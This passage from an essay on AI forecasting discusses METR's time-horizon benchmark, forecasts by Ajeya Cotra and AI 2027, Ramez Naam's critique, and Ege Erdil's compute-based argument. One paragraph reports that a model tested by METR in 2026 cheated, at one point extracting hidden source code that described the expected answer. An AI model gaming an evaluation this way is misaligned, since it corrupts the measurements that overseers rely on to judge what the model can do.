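Problems had also appeared with shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could raise its models' scores by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

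Cheating by models has made the measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating, much as the Atari record depended on whether tuned agents counted.

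*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations that METR published in November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, but the models were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

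### Forecasts that were too low or too high

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who had come third in the 2025 survey, made a personal forecast of the 50% time horizon for that year. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that by early March it already seemed clearly too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated time horizon twice as long as the previous leader's. Because that estimate was so uncertain, her forecast may have been less wrong than it appeared, but it again underestimated benchmark progress.

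*AI 2027* made the opposite error. One of its curves was superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read an 80% time horizon of four hours from this curve for the end of 2025. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because it requires more reliable success. By the end of the year, METR had published 80% estimates of 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The curve's value was more than seven times the higher estimate.

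Another commenter in the thread noted that *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the record was about 75%. The record had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. In 2025, an exponential curve was too low for the 50% time horizon, and a superexponential curve was too high for the 80% time horizon.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam criticizes what people infer from these curves, comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart imply. These data count strongly against using the trend in METR's benchmark to predict how long AI systems can work unaided in a company. They don't show that anyone misjudged the benchmark itself, because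 they measure different and messier work.

METR gives similar warnings. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. According to METR (2026), they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks, partly because models process images poorly.

### Erdil's case against extrapolating present abilities

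Ege Erdil objects to extrapolation for a different reason. In the Epoch AI newsletter *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he argues that it usually makes people underestimate what AI will do. The tasks that matter most in ten years may be ones that AI can't do at all today, so they have no trend to extend. He points out that a 2016 table of what AI could do didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text.

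Erdil applies this to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that 23% of it, or 4.6% of all work, would be profitable to automate. In Erdil's simplified version, cost savings of about 15% on those tasks raise output by roughly 0.8%. Erdil finds this estimate reasonable for a better version of today's language models but not for AI in general, because the 20% would grow as AI learned new tasks.

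He prefers to start from the human brain, which shows what a physical system can do with a given amount of computation. By his estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 in the first 30 years of life. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023, so he thinks AI still lacks a good enough algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most about 10^45 operations, and people have so far used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 on AI. He expects this cumulative total to grow a thousandfold by 2030.

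If the computation needed to find an algorithm for human-level AI is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, growth by three powers of ten gives a 3/15, or 20%, chance of finding it. Erdil halves this for uncertainty about the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher. The calculation avoids anchoring on present abilities, but it depends on a uniform distribution that no data support, whereas a benchmark forecast can be proved wrong within a year.

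Short-term benchmark forecasts are also much narrower than Acemoglu's estimate. One can forecast that SWE-bench Verified will reach 88% in a year without assuming anything about which new tasks AI will learn in the next ten years. Erdil himself accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do at some minimal level.

The forecasts above partly support this distinction. MATH started at 7% and FrontierMath at 2%, and both then made jumps that no one could have predicted from earlier scores, as ARC-AGI-3 did in 2026. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55% or more, were within about 7 points of the results. But Cybench started at 35%, well above a minimal level, and the forecasts from both the survey and the fitted curve were still far too low.

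Good benchmark forecasts also don't guarantee good forecasts of AI's wider effects. The median respondent in the 2025 survey expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many respondents had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold from Epoch AI's corrected starting value of $6.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the corrected one gives only $19.2 billion.
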